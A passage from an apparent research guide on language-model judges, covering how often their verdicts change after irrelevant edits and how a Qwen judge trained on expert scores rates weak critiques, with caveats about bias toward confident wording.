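Judges are also a little unstable. *Jagged Judges* found that nine models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts after edits that should make no difference, such as adding a random string of characters to the instructions or reversing the order of two arguments. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rate may be lower on ordinary ones. If a judge changes its verdict on 6% of arguments after a researcher adds hedges, the hedges may have had no effect, so she should first measure how often its verdicts change after irrelevant edits like these.

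Model judges are still useful for choosing which arguments people should rate. The researcher can have several judges score the plain, hedged and boosted versions of each argument, then send people the arguments whose scores differ most between versions. She should add some arguments at random, because people may react to wording that the models ignore. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* could also help identify difficult cases, because their verdicts were more likely to change under pressure where they had initially disagreed.

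### A judge trained on expert scores

Training a judge on human scores can make it more accurate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, using the critiques from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The model rates each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. The team then calculates the score by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

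They trained it on five different splits of the data and tested each version on critiques it hadn't seen. The trained model closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques as the human expert had. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. This table covers the critiques in one test split that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below:

| Who wrote the weak critiques | Number | Original model's average score | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
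|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The difference between 29% and 10% looks like a bias towards the style of model-written text. The team considers this possible and says the original model could have been rewarding fluency and confidence. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because model judges had helped filter the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset. The weak critiques that remained were therefore more likely to be ones that judges overrate. The team acknowledges this but considers the effect fairly weak because nobody had selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

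The percentages are also based on only about 17 and 4 critiques, so the averages may be more informative. The original model gave weak human-written critiques an average of 0.62, when they deserved 0.1 at most, and gave weak model-written ones 0.10 more. So most of its overrating was unrelated to who wrote the critique.

The team then tested both models on paraphrased critiques. The trained model kept its advantage, so it probably had not just memorised the wording of its training data. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear, and the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five splits. In a follow-up on one split, longer training improved results in both languages.

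However, the original model's scores had barely changed under paraphrasing either. It gave weak critiques high marks however they were phrased, so a judge can pass a paraphrase test and still be badly wrong. Paraphrases may also keep the tone of the original. If "firms will undoubtedly leave" becomes "there is no doubt that firms will go", the booster is still there. The team acknowledges that superficial cues could survive the rewriting. To test for a wording bias, they would have to add or remove hedges and boosters deliberately.

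The trained judge also can't serve as an independent check on the scores it learned from. If the expert preferred confident critiques, the training would have taught the model to prefer them too. A researcher could test this by giving the original and the trained model plain, hedged and boosted versions of the same critiques. If the trained model reacts more strongly to hedges than the original does, it learned that from the human scores. The expert may have preferred confident wording, or the weak critiques in the dataset may have contained more hedges, which the model learned to use as a shortcut for predicting low scores. To tell these apart, the researcher would need human ratings of the rewritten versions.
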